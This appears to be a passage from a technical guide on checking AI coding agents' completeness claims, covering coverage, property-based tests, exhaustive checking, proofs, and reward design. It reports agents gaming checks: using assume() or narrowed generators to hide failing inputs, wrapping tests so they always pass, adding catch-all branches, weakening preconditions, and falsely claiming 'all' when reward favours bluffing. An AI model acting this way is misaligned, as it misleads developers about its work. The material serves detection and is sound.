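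Agents nevertheless rely on their own tests to decide when work is finished. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten agents sequences of 20 requests on real Python projects and ran hidden tests after each request. The agents completed 66% to 84% of the requests. Their own tests barely lowered the chance that the work they submitted contained a mistake. In 23% to 43% of attempts, an agent working on a later request broke something that had worked, usually its own earlier work. An agent's report that all its tests pass is therefore weak evidence that it handled the cases it didn't test.

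A fresh conversation may not make the test writer independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined about 650 partly correct programs and found that programs which failed different tests often had the same underlying fault, and that particular models repeated the same faulty reasoning. Using another model to write the tests is a sensible precaution, though *Who Verifies the Builder?* leaves open whether this is necessary.

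Tests can miss a place in the code as well as an input. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a model-written test for a change to the web framework Django that should have checked two locations but checked only one, so a wrong patch passed. The checker should take the rules and awkward inputs from the request before reading the code, as with the expected change at each place. When the request doesn't give a rule, as with negative amounts, the developer has to supply it.

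### What an agent may claim from a coverage report

| Evidence | What the agent may claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No test ran a line or took a branch | "This line or branch is untested" | Whether the code there is correct |
| 100% statement and branch coverage | "The tests run every statement and take every branch in these files" | Whether the tests check the results, and whether a case is missing |
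| The tests kill every non-equivalent mutant | "The tests detect every non-equivalent fault that the tool planted in these lines" | Other faults, missing code and errors that the tests treat as correct |
| A passing test for each rule in the request | "Each listed rule holds for the inputs tested" | Other inputs, and rules that nobody listed |

None of these supports "all edge cases handled". For the late fee, an agent could write:

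At the commit proposed for release, five tests run all six statements and all four branches of `late_fee`. They detect nine of ten planted faults, and the tenth, `fee >= 50`, doesn't change the result. The tests include a payment exactly 30 days late, an exempt customer, and fees below and above the cap. The same agent wrote the code and the tests. No test uses a negative amount, because it's unclear from the request whether credit notes can incur a fee.

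## Testing many generated inputs against a stated property

People chose all the inputs in the tests of `late_fee`, and none was a credit note. A property-based test checks one general rule on many inputs that a program generates. For `late_fee`, the rule could be that the fee is never below 0 or above 50, and the test would try random whole numbers for the amount and the days late. Some of those amounts are negative, so the test soon fails on an overdue credit note. Random values of `n` will also eventually include 0, which crashes `share`. Coverage and mutation testing missed both gaps. Random inputs can expose them because they come from a description of what the function accepts, not from its code.

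Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a library for the programming language Haskell. Many common languages now have a similar library, such as Hypothesis for Python.

### How a property-based test runs

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the statement that such a test checks as

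∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

Here f is the function under test, X is the set of possible inputs, pre(x) means that x is a valid input, and P is the property. This is a completeness claim whose domain is the valid inputs. The set is usually too large to try in full, so the library tries a sample, using a loop that Keles (2026), in *Ephyra*, traces back to QuickCheck:

1. A generator draws an input. Hypothesis calls its generators strategies, and `st.lists(st.integers())` is one that produces lists of whole numbers.
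2. The library discards the input if it is invalid. Otherwise it runs the function and checks the property.
3. If the property holds, the library draws another input, up to a set number. The default in Hypothesis is 100.
4. If the property fails, the library shrinks the input. It tries simpler versions, keeps any that still fail, and prints the simplest failing input it finds.

Shrinking a failing input makes the failure easier to understand. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting function that loses elements equal to the one it is comparing against. A random failing list might have 40 numbers, but the simplest is `[0, 0]`, which shows that duplicates are the problem. Hypothesis and many other modern libraries build each input from a stream of random data and shrink that stream, so the simplified inputs still follow the generator's rules.

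### From "handles all date strings" to a failing input

Suppose an agent adds two functions to the billing program, one to write dates and one to read them, and reports that the reader "handles all date strings". A natural property to test is the round trip, which means that if the program writes a date and reads the result, it should get the same date back.

```python
DAYS = [31, 28, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31]

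def format_date(d):
    return f"{d.day:02}/{d.month:02}/{d.year % 100:02}"

def parse_date(text):
    day, month, year = (int(part) for part in text.split("/"))
    if day > DAYS[month - 1]:
        raise ValueError("no such day")
    return date(2000 + year, month, day)

@given(st.dates())
def test_round_trip(d):
    assert parse_date(format_date(d)) == d
```

The strategy `st.dates()` draws dates from years 1 to 9999, and the property fails for every year outside 2000–2099, so the test fails almost immediately. Shrinking reduces the failure to a simple case such as 1 January 1999, which `format_date` writes as `01/01/99` and `parse_date` reads as 1 January 2099. The agent changes both functions to use four-digit years and runs the test again. It may well pass on 100 dates even though `parse_date` still rejects every 29 February, because the table lists only 28 days for February.

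### What a pass means

The formula for sampling places also applies to inputs. If a fault affects one input in 1,000, a test with 100 inputs finds it about 9.5% of the time, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000. Leap days are rarer still, at roughly one date in 1,500. A generator that chose every date with equal probability would include one among 100 inputs only 6% of the time, and would need about 4,500 inputs for a 95% chance. Raising the number of inputs takes one line in Hypothesis. (The calendar from year 1 to 9999 has only about 3.65 million dates, so here a program could simply try them all.)

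However, generators usually pick boundary values, such as zero, an empty list or the ends of a permitted range, more often than other values, because code often fails on them. Suppose a date generator takes one input in 20 from a list of ten awkward dates that includes 29 February 2028. Each input then has a probability of about 1 in 180 of being a leap day. A run of 100 inputs has a 43% chance of including one, and about 530 inputs give a 95% chance.

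Making the generator favour certain values helps only with the values somebody thought of. It also changes what a pass means. If all 3,000 inputs pass, the 95% upper bound of 0.1% applies to the failure rate on the generator's inputs, which can be very different from the failure rate on customers' dates.

A generator that is too narrow is worse, because running more inputs doesn't fix it. An agent might restrict the test to dates from 2025 to 2027, which seems sensible for invoices. Those three years contain no leap day, so even a million inputs would miss a bug that occurs only on 29 February. An agent can also narrow the inputs with Hypothesis's `assume()` function, which discards any that fail a condition. If the test fails on 29 February, the agent might add `assume(d.day <= 28)` and report a pass.

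Jing and colleagues often found both mistakes when they planted faults in Python libraries and asked models to find them with Hypothesis. In a sample of the failed attempts, 31% used `assume()` to discard the inputs that would have triggered the fault, and another 31% drew values from a range that didn't include them.

Even a careful test can miss faults by skipping too many inputs. Naziri and colleagues describe a test of the database PostgreSQL that skips any query the server rejects, because some generated queries are invalid. The test therefore can't detect a server that wrongly rejects a valid query. A date test that skipped every string `parse_date` rejects would miss the leap-day fault for the same reason.

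The round-trip test also leaves most of the claim untested, because it gives `parse_date` only strings that `format_date` wrote. "All date strings" might include `2028-02-29`, `1 March 2028` or `3/4/28`. Testing those takes a string generator and a rule for which strings the program should accept, and the developer may have to supply that rule. A checker can treat the strings the generator can produce as the agent's definition of "all".

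### Where properties come from

| Kind of property | Example in the billing program | Wrong code that would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip | Writing a date and reading it back gives the same date | Both functions put the month before the day |
| Invariant | The late fee is between 0 and 50 | A rate of 3% instead of 2% |
| Comparison with another version | A dollar customer gets the same invoice from the old and new code | A fault that both versions share |
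| Relation between runs | Paying later never lowers the fee | A fee that is always 0 |

The property to test usually comes from documentation. Naziri and colleagues examined a sample of 500 property-based tests that Claude Opus 5 wrote for ten programs, and estimated that the documentation stated the property for 78% of them. About 41% of the tests compared the output with that of another run or implementation instead of checking a fixed condition.

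Comparing the old and new versions suits the claim "no behaviour changed", because nobody has to write down what the right output is. The checker first holds constant anything that varies between runs, such as the invoice number or today's date, then runs both versions on each generated input and compares the results. For the billing program, the generator would produce only customers billed in dollars, whose invoices should stay the same. Unlike last month's invoices, generated ones can include cases that haven't happened yet, such as an invoice for zero.

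Keles used this method to test rewrites of GNU coreutils (the basic Unix commands), the command shell bash and the version-control program git. AI agents wrote the generators, and the tests compared each rewrite with the original program. The tests found 30, 17 and 14 bugs, respectively, and the agents' work cost about $200 in total.

Two functions in the same program can also check each other. Naziri and colleagues describe a test that gets the n-th value in a group of rows from PostgreSQL, gets the whole group as a list, and compares the two results. They differed when rows tied in the sort order. But a comparison shows only whether two results agree. If the old billing code rounded a total wrongly, the new code would have to make the same error to pass the test.

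### Weak and wrong properties

A property can be true of the correct program and also of many wrong ones. *Beyond Superficial Tests* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with sorting. A function that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on always passes a test that the output is in order, and a function that reverses its input always passes a test that the elements are unchanged. A test must check both properties to reject both functions.

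Their system, PROBE, searches for this weakness. One agent writes a property-based test, and another writes a deliberately wrong version of the function that still passes. The first agent then strengthens the property, and the two repeat the process until the second can't find a wrong version that passes or they reach a limit on attempts. Li and colleagues used mutation testing to compare systems on 82 functions for which every system had produced a passing test. PROBE's best version killed 78.0% of the mutants. The same model without PROBE killed 68.2%, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 killed 70.8%.

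Three reviewers also read 20 tests from each of four systems. All 20 from Claude Code were correct, compared with 19 from PROBE, so Claude Code's lower score probably reflects properties that were valid but too general. The samples are small, but a checker may likewise see a correct, passing test and not notice how little it requires. The checker can also apply the remedy by hand. For the date functions, they could swap the day and month in both functions and rerun the round-trip test, which would still pass despite the error.

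An agent can also write a test that passes whether or not the code is correct. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) describes a property test that passed at first because the agent had wrapped all of it in code that catches errors. When the agent reviewed the test and removed the wrapper, the test failed and exposed a real bug.

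The opposite mistake is to test a property that the program never promised. An agent tested that the Easter function in the Python library dateutil always returns a Sunday, but the function returned a Friday for the year 2480. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can return dates in the older Julian calendar. PROBE made a similar misreading in its one incorrect test, taking a mathematical function's "less than" in its ordinary sense.

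### What agents find with these tests

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues ran the largest early test of agents on this task. They prompted Claude Opus 4.1, running in Claude Code, to read a Python module, propose properties based on claims in its code or documentation, write Hypothesis tests and decide whether each failure was a real bug. The agent worked through 933 modules from 100 packages and wrote 984 bug reports.

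Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. A separate ranking by a model picked out 21 top reports, of which 18 were valid. One valid bug was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, where a function that should never return negative numbers sometimes did. The maintainers merged a fix.

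The whole run cost $5,474, or $5.56 per report. At a 56% validity rate, that is $9.93 per valid bug, which is probably optimistic. The 50 reports came from the 80% that a model had ranked highest, and if none of the remaining fifth were valid, the cost would be about $12.40 per valid bug. The figure also excludes the time people spent checking, which in a later phase averaged one hour per bug for expert reviewers. Validity is also a matter of judgement, since the two reviewers of the original 50 agreed only weakly before discussing their verdicts (Cohen's kappa of 0.31).

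These results show that agents can find bugs with property-based tests, but not how many they miss, because nobody has a list of all the bugs in those packages. The agent filed no report on 147 modules, which may be correct or may contain bugs it missed. The prompt instructed the agent to test a few high-value properties and to prefer generators that left out some valid inputs over ones that included invalid inputs, with the note that "90% is good enough". These instructions suit a tool that shouldn't waste maintainers' time, but they are poorly suited to checking a claim that covers every input.

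PBT-Bench can measure what share of the bugs a model finds because Jing and colleagues planted them. They put 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, spread over 100 problems, and chose bugs that ordinary random inputs would rarely trigger. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83.4% of the bugs, including every bug in 67% of the problems. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%.

Opus 4.8 did much worse when the prompt asked only for a test that fails on the current code. It found at least one bug in 97% of the problems but every bug in only 12%, because it stopped after the first. Overall, it found 39.3% of the bugs. An agent that stops after one bug has no grounds for saying that it found them all. Jing and colleagues discarded problems that two reference models, one of them Sonnet 4.6, both solved completely at the first attempt, so the models would probably find a larger share of the bugs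 in an unfiltered set. But a Hypothesis test could catch every planted bug, which isn't true of bugs in general.

### Property-based tests against example tests

Savitha Ravi and Michael Coblenz presented *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* at SPLASH (2025), a conference on programming languages and software. Jing and colleagues cite it for the claims that random inputs exercise more of a program than hand-picked ones, and that a good property-based test is harder to write than a unit test, which checks particular examples.

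The two prompts in PBT-Bench allow a rough comparison of hand-picked examples and property-based tests. No model used Hypothesis with the open prompt, so those tests were hand-picked examples. The other prompt required Hypothesis tests that covered the documentation. Recall was higher with this second prompt for six of the original eight models, by between 5.5 and 24.5 percentage points, and lower for two, by 3.2 and 8.0 points. The prompts also set different goals, so the gains don't come from property-based testing alone. For Opus 4.8, the researchers think the instruction to cover everything was probably what mattered.

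In the failures the researchers sampled, example tests most often had a wrong expected value (59%) or used a few inputs that missed the bug (32%). The property-based tests mostly had suitable properties but searched the wrong inputs.

Agents can now test much more than Python libraries. Naziri and colleagues ran the same kind of agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, including databases, compilers and the remote-login program OpenSSH. They filed 180 bug reports. Others had independently reported 44 of those bugs. Of the remaining 136, maintainers had confirmed 65 and rejected three, and the rest were awaiting an answer. In a sample of 30 distinct test failures, only nine were real bugs. That rate isn't comparable with the 56% above, because the 56% covers only failures that the agent had judged to be bugs and a model had then ranked.

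A search that finds many bugs may provide little evidence about the remaining code. In Keles's study, an agent worked on five programs for about eight hours each and found 80 bugs for $330, while its tests ran between 22% and 36% of each program's code. When Keles kept the system running after the campaign, it found 72 more. Keles also reports that agents tuning a generator to a metric sometimes raised the score without improving the tests, so a generator's score for variety is weak evidence that it covers "all" inputs.

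### Estimating what the inputs have not shown

When a long run finds no failure, a checker may want to know how likely the next input is to produce one. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applies a method from ecology to this question. An ecologist who samples insects in a rain forest finds some species many times and others only once, and uses the rare ones to estimate how many species the sample missed. Each generated input corresponds to an insect, and each distinct program behaviour, such as a path through the code, to a species.

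The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is

f₁ / n

where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once. To see why, remove one of the n inputs at random. Its behaviour is missing from the others only if that behaviour occurred once, which has a probability of f₁/n. The next input is in nearly the same position as the removed one.

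Suppose a checker runs the corrected `parse_date`, with four-digit years, on 1,000 generated strings, with these invented results:

| Behaviour | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Accepts the date | 640 |
| Rejects text that isn't three numbers | 237 |
| Rejects it with "no such day" | 120 |
| Rejects day zero | 2 |
| Rejects year zero | 1 |

One behaviour occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is 1/1,000. No failure has occurred yet, so a failure would count as a new behaviour. The estimate is therefore also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error (Böhme, 2018, *Assurance in Software Testing*).

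The behaviours seen once and twice also give an estimate of how many remain unseen, f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. The estimate here is 1/2, which suggests the checker has seen nearly every behaviour the generator's inputs can trigger. By Böhme's formula for continuing a run, another 1,000 inputs would lower the chance of a new behaviour to about 1 in 7,400. These figures all depend on one string with the year zero, so they are very rough.

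The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate after 1,000 passing inputs. The Good–Turing estimate is lower, but it has no stated confidence level and would be zero if no behaviour had occurred exactly once. It is more useful for deciding when to stop testing, because it shows whether testing is still revealing new behaviour.

Three assumptions limit what the estimate says about "all date strings":

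- The inputs are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Many fuzzers break this assumption by building new inputs from earlier ones that looked interesting. Böhme tested the estimates on one such fuzzer, AFL, with six programs, and found that they still became more accurate as the run went on.
- The test recognises a failure when one happens. If the checker's test doesn't know that 29 February 2028 is a real date, `parse_date` rejects it with "no such day" and the string joins the 120 correct rejections in the table.
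- Later inputs come from the same generator. If the generator draws months only from 1 to 12, the estimate excludes a string with month 13, which makes `parse_date` crash with an index error.

The estimate also covers only how often the generator would hit a fault, not whether one exists. Böhme cites an older argument by Hamlet and Taylor that however long a fuzzer runs without finding a vulnerability, nobody can report with any confidence that none exists.

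## Checking or proving every possible case

Random inputs can expose a fault but can't rule one out. For some claims, a checker can go further and have a program test every case, or find a proof that covers them all. Of these methods, a compiler check takes the least work and a formal proof the most, and they guarantee different things.

### Compiler checks that no case is missing

Suppose a Rust version of the billing program gives every invoice one of three statuses and turns each into text for the customer:

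```rust
enum Status { Draft, Sent, Paid }

fn label(s: Status) -> &'static str {
    match s {
        Status::Draft => "Draft",
        Status::Sent => "Awaiting payment",
        Status::Paid => "Paid",
    }
}
```

In Rust, an `enum` is a type with a fixed list of variants, and the compiler rejects a `match` that leaves one out. If a developer adds a fourth status, `Disputed`, the build fails and the error message shows the missing variant. A successful build therefore confirms part of an agent's claim that it "handled the new status everywhere".

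A catch-all branch defeats the check because the pattern `_` matches whatever remains. If the last branch were `_ => "Paid"`, the program would still compile, and customers who dispute an invoice would see "Paid". An agent facing ten build errors can clear them all by adding a catch-all branch. To detect this, the checker can delete the catch-all branches in a scratch copy and build again. The errors will then list the statuses that have no branch of their own.

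TypeScript developers get the same check by using `never`, a type that has no values:

```typescript
type Status = "draft" | "sent" | "paid";

function label(s: Status): string {
  switch (s) {
    case "draft": return "Draft";
    case "sent": return "Awaiting payment";
    case "paid": return "Paid";
    default: {
      const missed: never = s;
      return missed;
    }
  }
}
```

The three cases cover every status, so the compiler accepts the assignment to `missed`. Adding `"disputed"` to the type leaves one value unhandled, so the assignment becomes an error. In Python, a call to `assert_never(s)` in a final `case _:` branch works the same way, but only if the developer runs a type checker. An ordinary `default` that returns some text hides the new status, just as `_` does in Rust.

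An exhaustiveness check guarantees only that every variant reaches some branch, not that the branch is correct. `Status::Disputed => "Paid"` compiles, and so does an `if` elsewhere that treats every status other than draft as a bill to collect. TypeScript and Python also don't check values that arrive while the program runs, so a database may supply a status that the type doesn't list.

### Running every input

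Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, describe a function that reverses the digits of a signed 32-bit integer, so that 123 becomes 321, and returns 0 if the result doesn't fit in 32 bits. The function has 2³² possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, and a computer running 10 million tests a second can try them all in about 7 minutes. Similarly, a comment in Oil Shell's *float test.cc* recommends testing every 32-bit floating-point number and gives a time of 12 minutes on a single thread.

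Adding a second input of the same size raises the number of cases to 2⁶⁴, and checking them all would take about 58,000 years at the same speed. The method therefore suits functions with one small input or several very small ones. It would work for the billing program's date functions, because running the round-trip test on every date, including all 2,424 leap days, would take seconds.

Nobody can write 4.3 billion expected answers by hand, so the test still needs a property to check or a second implementation to compare with. For the digit reversal, a slower version that uses 64-bit numbers would do. The guarantee also assumes that the result depends only on the inputs. Trying every amount in `send_invoice` for one customer gives no evidence that it works for a customer with a different account.

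### Every input up to a size limit

Lists and strings can be any length, but a program can try all the small ones. There are 3,906 lists of up to five elements with whole-number values from 0 to 4. Testing all of them would catch the sorting function that loses duplicates, because it fails on `[0, 0]`.

The argument for checking only inputs up to a small size is the small-scope hypothesis, which holds that most faults show up on some small input. The evidence for it is mixed in quality. *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (2025) tried size limits from 3 to 7 on 28 problems and found that 3 was close to ideal. But it measured how many test cases a program needed to tell rival specifications apart, not how many faults a larger limit would have caught.

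The hypothesis is about the number of elements or objects, and it fails when the fault depends on how large a number is. Without its overflow check, the digit-reversal function first goes wrong at 1,000,000,003, because 3,000,000,001 doesn't fit in a signed 32-bit integer. In the billing program, the cap on `late_fee` applies only above 2,500, so a test of every amount up to 1,000 never reaches it. The hypothesis can also fail for list length. A binary search that computes its midpoint as `(lo + hi) / 2` with signed 32-bit integers overflows only on lists of more than a billion elements.

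*Testing data types implementations from algebraic specifications* (2008) calls the step from "passes every test up to this size" to "passes every test" a regularity hypothesis. This is an assumption about the program that the tests can't establish.

### Model checkers

A bounded model checker, such as CBMC for C or Kani for Rust, checks many inputs at once without running the program. It unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and combines the program with the negation of the property being checked in one logical formula. A solver then looks for values that make the formula true, which would be a counterexample. If the solver proves there are none, the property holds for every input that stays within the loop limit, even if there are 2¹²⁸ of them. Some formulas, especially those with a lot of multiplication, are too hard for the solver to decide.

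Sometimes the limit excludes no cases. The digit-reversal loop removes one digit per pass, and no 32-bit integer has more than ten digits, so ten passes cover every input. The tool can confirm this by also checking that no input needs an eleventh. Without such a cutoff, a tool can miss cases beyond the limit. For example, *CDDiff* (2014), which compares software design diagrams, finds any difference that appears within the chosen size but can miss one that needs more objects. *Rózsa* (2026), on automated proofs of equations, points out that checking finitely many cases can't establish a statement about infinitely many without a proved cutoff or an argument that covers them all.

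Other model checkers explore the orders in which events can happen. Suppose two workers in the billing program each check whether an invoice has gone out and then send it. Their four steps can occur in six orders, and in four of those both workers check before either sends, so the customer gets two invoices. Ordinary tests may never run one of those four orders, but a model checker tries all six. With three workers, there are 90 possible orders. The guarantee applies only to the number of workers used in the analysis, and often to a simplified description of the program rather than its code.

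### Proving it for every input

A deductive proof has no size limit. The developer writes a specification, which consists of a precondition that inputs must meet and a postcondition that the result must satisfy, and a tool checks a proof that the code always meets it. Here is a function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, that finds a customer's largest invoice:

```dafny
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
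  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < |a| && a[i] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |a|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |a|
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
    invariant exists i :: 0 <= i < k && a[i] == m
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the list isn't empty. The `ensures` lines promise that no invoice is larger than `m` and that `m` is one of the invoices. The invariants state the same two facts for the first `k` invoices only. Dafny then has to establish three things:

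1. The invariants hold before the loop, when `m` is the first invoice and `k` is 1.
2. If they hold for the first `k` invoices, one more pass makes them hold for `k + 1`.
3. When the loop ends, `k` equals the length of the list, so the invariants become the postcondition.

Dafny passes these steps to a solver, and also checks that the loop ends and never reads past the end of the list. In Lean, another proof language, a person or model writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it.

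A proof covers only inputs that satisfy the precondition. The proof of `Largest` doesn't cover a customer with no invoices, and Dafny can't stop a Python program from calling the compiled function with an empty list. An agent that can't finish a proof could also add `requires |a| < 10`, which has the same effect as an `assume()` that discards awkward inputs.

### How often language models succeed

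Until recently, writing proofs took too much expert time for ordinary software. Several benchmarks now measure whether models can write them. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) took existing programs, removed the hints that Dafny needs to verify them, and tested whether models could restore the hints. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) repeated that test and also had nine models write both code and proof from formal specifications, using Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for Rust. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) used programming-contest problems in Rust. *P³* (2026) reports results on Verina, a set of 189 Lean tasks, and *Vero* (2026) reports results on 43 programs of several modules each.

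| Benchmark and date | What the model wrote | Best single result |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, June 2024 | Proof hints | 68% |
| DafnyBench, September 2025 | Proof hints | 89% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Vericoding, September 2025 | Code and proof, five attempts on most tasks | 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus, 17.9% in Lean |
| VeriContest, May 2026 | Proof only, one attempt | 13.8% (GPT-5.5) |
| VeriContest, May 2026 | Specification, code and proof, one attempt | 6.8% (GPT-5.5) |
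| Verina, August 2026 | Code and proof in Lean | 74.6% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Vero, August 2026 | Code and proofs for a whole program in Lean | 27 of 43 programs |

Most rows aren't comparable because the tasks and the number of attempts differ. Bursuc and colleagues included Verina's tasks, and their best model solved 15.3% of them in Lean, which allows a rough comparison over time. *AlgoVeri* (2026), which used matching specifications in all three languages, also found Dafny the easiest for models.

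Proving short functions correct may no longer be the obstacle. Serbanuta and colleagues restated VeriContest's specifications in Lean and let Claude Opus 5.5 revise each proof using the checker's feedback. The model proved all 1,325 theorems for the benchmark's 1,007 problems, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. The researchers sell the verifier they used, but they also ran the benchmark's own Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest proofs. Opus 5.5 solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. The Verus proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen some of them.

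Larger programs are still harder to prove correct. The strongest agent in *Vero* proved over 80% of the individual specifications but often failed to make the parts of a whole program fit together. *Vero* also contains few programs whose parts run at the same time, where a possible order of events is most likely to be overlooked.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows that the code meets the specification, but the specification may not match what the developer wanted. If `Largest` had only its first `ensures` line, a version that always added a billion to the right answer would still pass verification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a worse specification for the same task. It accepts any result that isn't negative, so a function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification.

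They also measured how often this kind of gap occurs. Using a published method, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote Dafny programs for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of them. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, probably because the example in the method's prompt had none. For these programs, Dafny had proved little more than that they finish without certain errors. Vempaty and colleagues then used a stricter system that requires a postcondition tied to a separate specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on VeriContest problems. Weak specifications are a likely cause, though errors in translation or in the tests could explain some failures.

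Human review doesn't catch every weak specification. Xie and colleagues had experts review their postconditions, then turned most of them into programs and ran those on deliberately wrong answers. This exposed 60 incomplete postconditions. One, for a function that finds the first and last positions of a number in a list, accepted −9 and −8 as positions. Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

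Verification is more likely to miss a mistake when the agent writes the specification after the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) points out that a specification, like an agent's own tests, can copy a program's mistake, so the faulty program passes verification.

Feeding wrong answers to the postcondition, as Xie and colleagues did, is an easy check that needs no knowledge of proofs. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes another. One model translates the specification into plain English without seeing the request, and a second model compares the translation with the request. On textbook Dafny programs, this method rejected 94.5% of the pairs in which the specification didn't match the request, all of which Dafny had verified, and accepted about 92% of the pairs that did match. Most of the mismatches were planted, so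 real ones may be harder to spot. A developer can also read the translation directly.

Proofs also depend on assumptions about things they don't cover. Verus has commands such as `assume` that make it accept a statement without proof, and Lean has `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. A checker should search for these or use a setting that forbids them. If the code is translated before it is proved, the proof also depends on the translation being correct. Serbanuta and colleagues had to rewrite the code or a definition for 27 problems, and in one program they replaced a floating-point square root with an integer one because their tool has no model of floating-point numbers. They tested the translated programs on 19,555 cases without finding a disagreement, but those cases are only a sample. A proof about `late_fee` in exact arithmetic would likewise not cover the rounding in Python,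 and no proof of the source code covers a faulty library, compiler or processor.

### Which claims fit these methods

| What the agent reports | A form that a tool can settle | Method |
|---|---|---|
| "Handled the new status everywhere" | Every `match` on a status names every variant | Compiler |
| "Handles all dates" | Every date from year 1 to 9999 survives writing and reading | Running every input |
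| "No behaviour changed" in `late_fee` | The old and new versions agree on every input of the declared types | Bounded model checker or proof |
| "Fixed the duplicate invoices" | No order of steps by up to three workers sends an invoice twice | Model checker |
| "Handles all edge cases" in `Largest` | Every list that meets the precondition gives a result that meets the postcondition | Proof |

Developers can sometimes change the code so that the compiler can check a claim. If a Rust version of `send_invoice` required a `BillingCurrency`, a type that the program can create only from a customer's account, the compiler would reject the three calls that hard-code dollars. It would still accept a call that passed the wrong customer's currency.

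Other claims can't be checked or proved this way. "Fixed all the security problems" has no list of problems to go through, and whether an agent "made every error message clear" depends on a reader's judgement. "Reviewed every file" still has to be checked against the agent's log.

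## Rewarding and penalising completeness claims in training

In reinforcement learning, a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The model learns whatever earns a high reward, even if its developers wanted something else. A grader that reads only the closing message can reward a false claim that the agent handled everything, which teaches the model to make such claims.

The checks that help a developer judge an agent's report can also help a grader score thousands of reports in training. The agent will adapt to those checks, though not always by doing better work.

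### Turning a report into a reward

A checker can score a report in four steps:

1. Extract each claim that somebody could check, including implied ones such as "Done". Yang and colleagues tested a claim detector on 409 reports containing 2,356 such claims, or about six per report.
2. Restate each claim, taking its domain from the developer's request and specifying the commit, the exclusions and the condition.
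3. Run the checks that suit the claim. For "updated all callers", these are searches for call sites and a test or query for each one.
4. Assign one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | The checker has a counterexample | A call through the alias `bill` still has two arguments |
| Complete over a listed domain | The checker listed every member of the stated domain, and each one meets the condition | Every text match for `send_invoice(`, in ignored files too, has a currency |
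| Supported by a sample | A random sample contained no counterexample | 300 of 10,000 edits, chosen at random, are all correct |
| Unsupported | The checks found no counterexample but don't cover the domain | "All callers", after a search for direct calls only |

Marking a claim "unsupported" describes the evidence for it, and the claim may still be true. A checker that only repeated the hypothetical agent's text search would mark "updated all callers" as unsupported, but one that also ran a reference lookup would find the alias calls and refute the claim.

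Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the report separately from the work. They suggest testing a grader on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. Only the reporting score should differ. For the billing program, the 37 correct calls would earn the same credit whether the agent claimed to have updated all the callers or listed the gaps.

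### How large the penalty has to be

An honest report has to get a higher reporting score than a bluff. As an invented example, suppose a claim of "all" gets 1 unless the checker refutes it, in which case the agent loses L. A scoped claim, which states what it covers and what the agent left unchecked, always gets 0.5. The agent has handled every place with probability 0.6. If it missed any, the checker finds a miss with probability q.

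A claim of "all" earns 1 if the work is complete, or if the work is incomplete and the checker overlooks the miss. Its average reward is

0.6 + 0.4(1 − q) − 0.4qL

which simplifies to 1 − 0.4q(1 + L). The scoped claim pays better when this is below 0.5, so L must exceed 1.25/q − 1. That is 1.5 if the checker finds half of the misses and 11.5 if it finds one in ten.

The size of the penalty also determines how confident an agent must be before "all" pays better:

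| Chance that the checker finds an existing miss | L must exceed, if the agent is 60% sure its work is complete | If it is 90% sure | If it knows it missed a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 9 | 0 |
| 10% | 11.5 | 49 | 4 |

An agent earns more reward by lying when the checker is weak and the penalty is small. If the checker finds one miss in ten and the penalty L is 1.5, an agent that knows it missed a caller averages 0.75 for saying "all" and 0.5 for admitting the gap. If the checker can only repeat the agent's own search, the detection rate q is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter lying. Improving the checker's recall is therefore usually better than raising the penalty, especially since large penalties have side effects.

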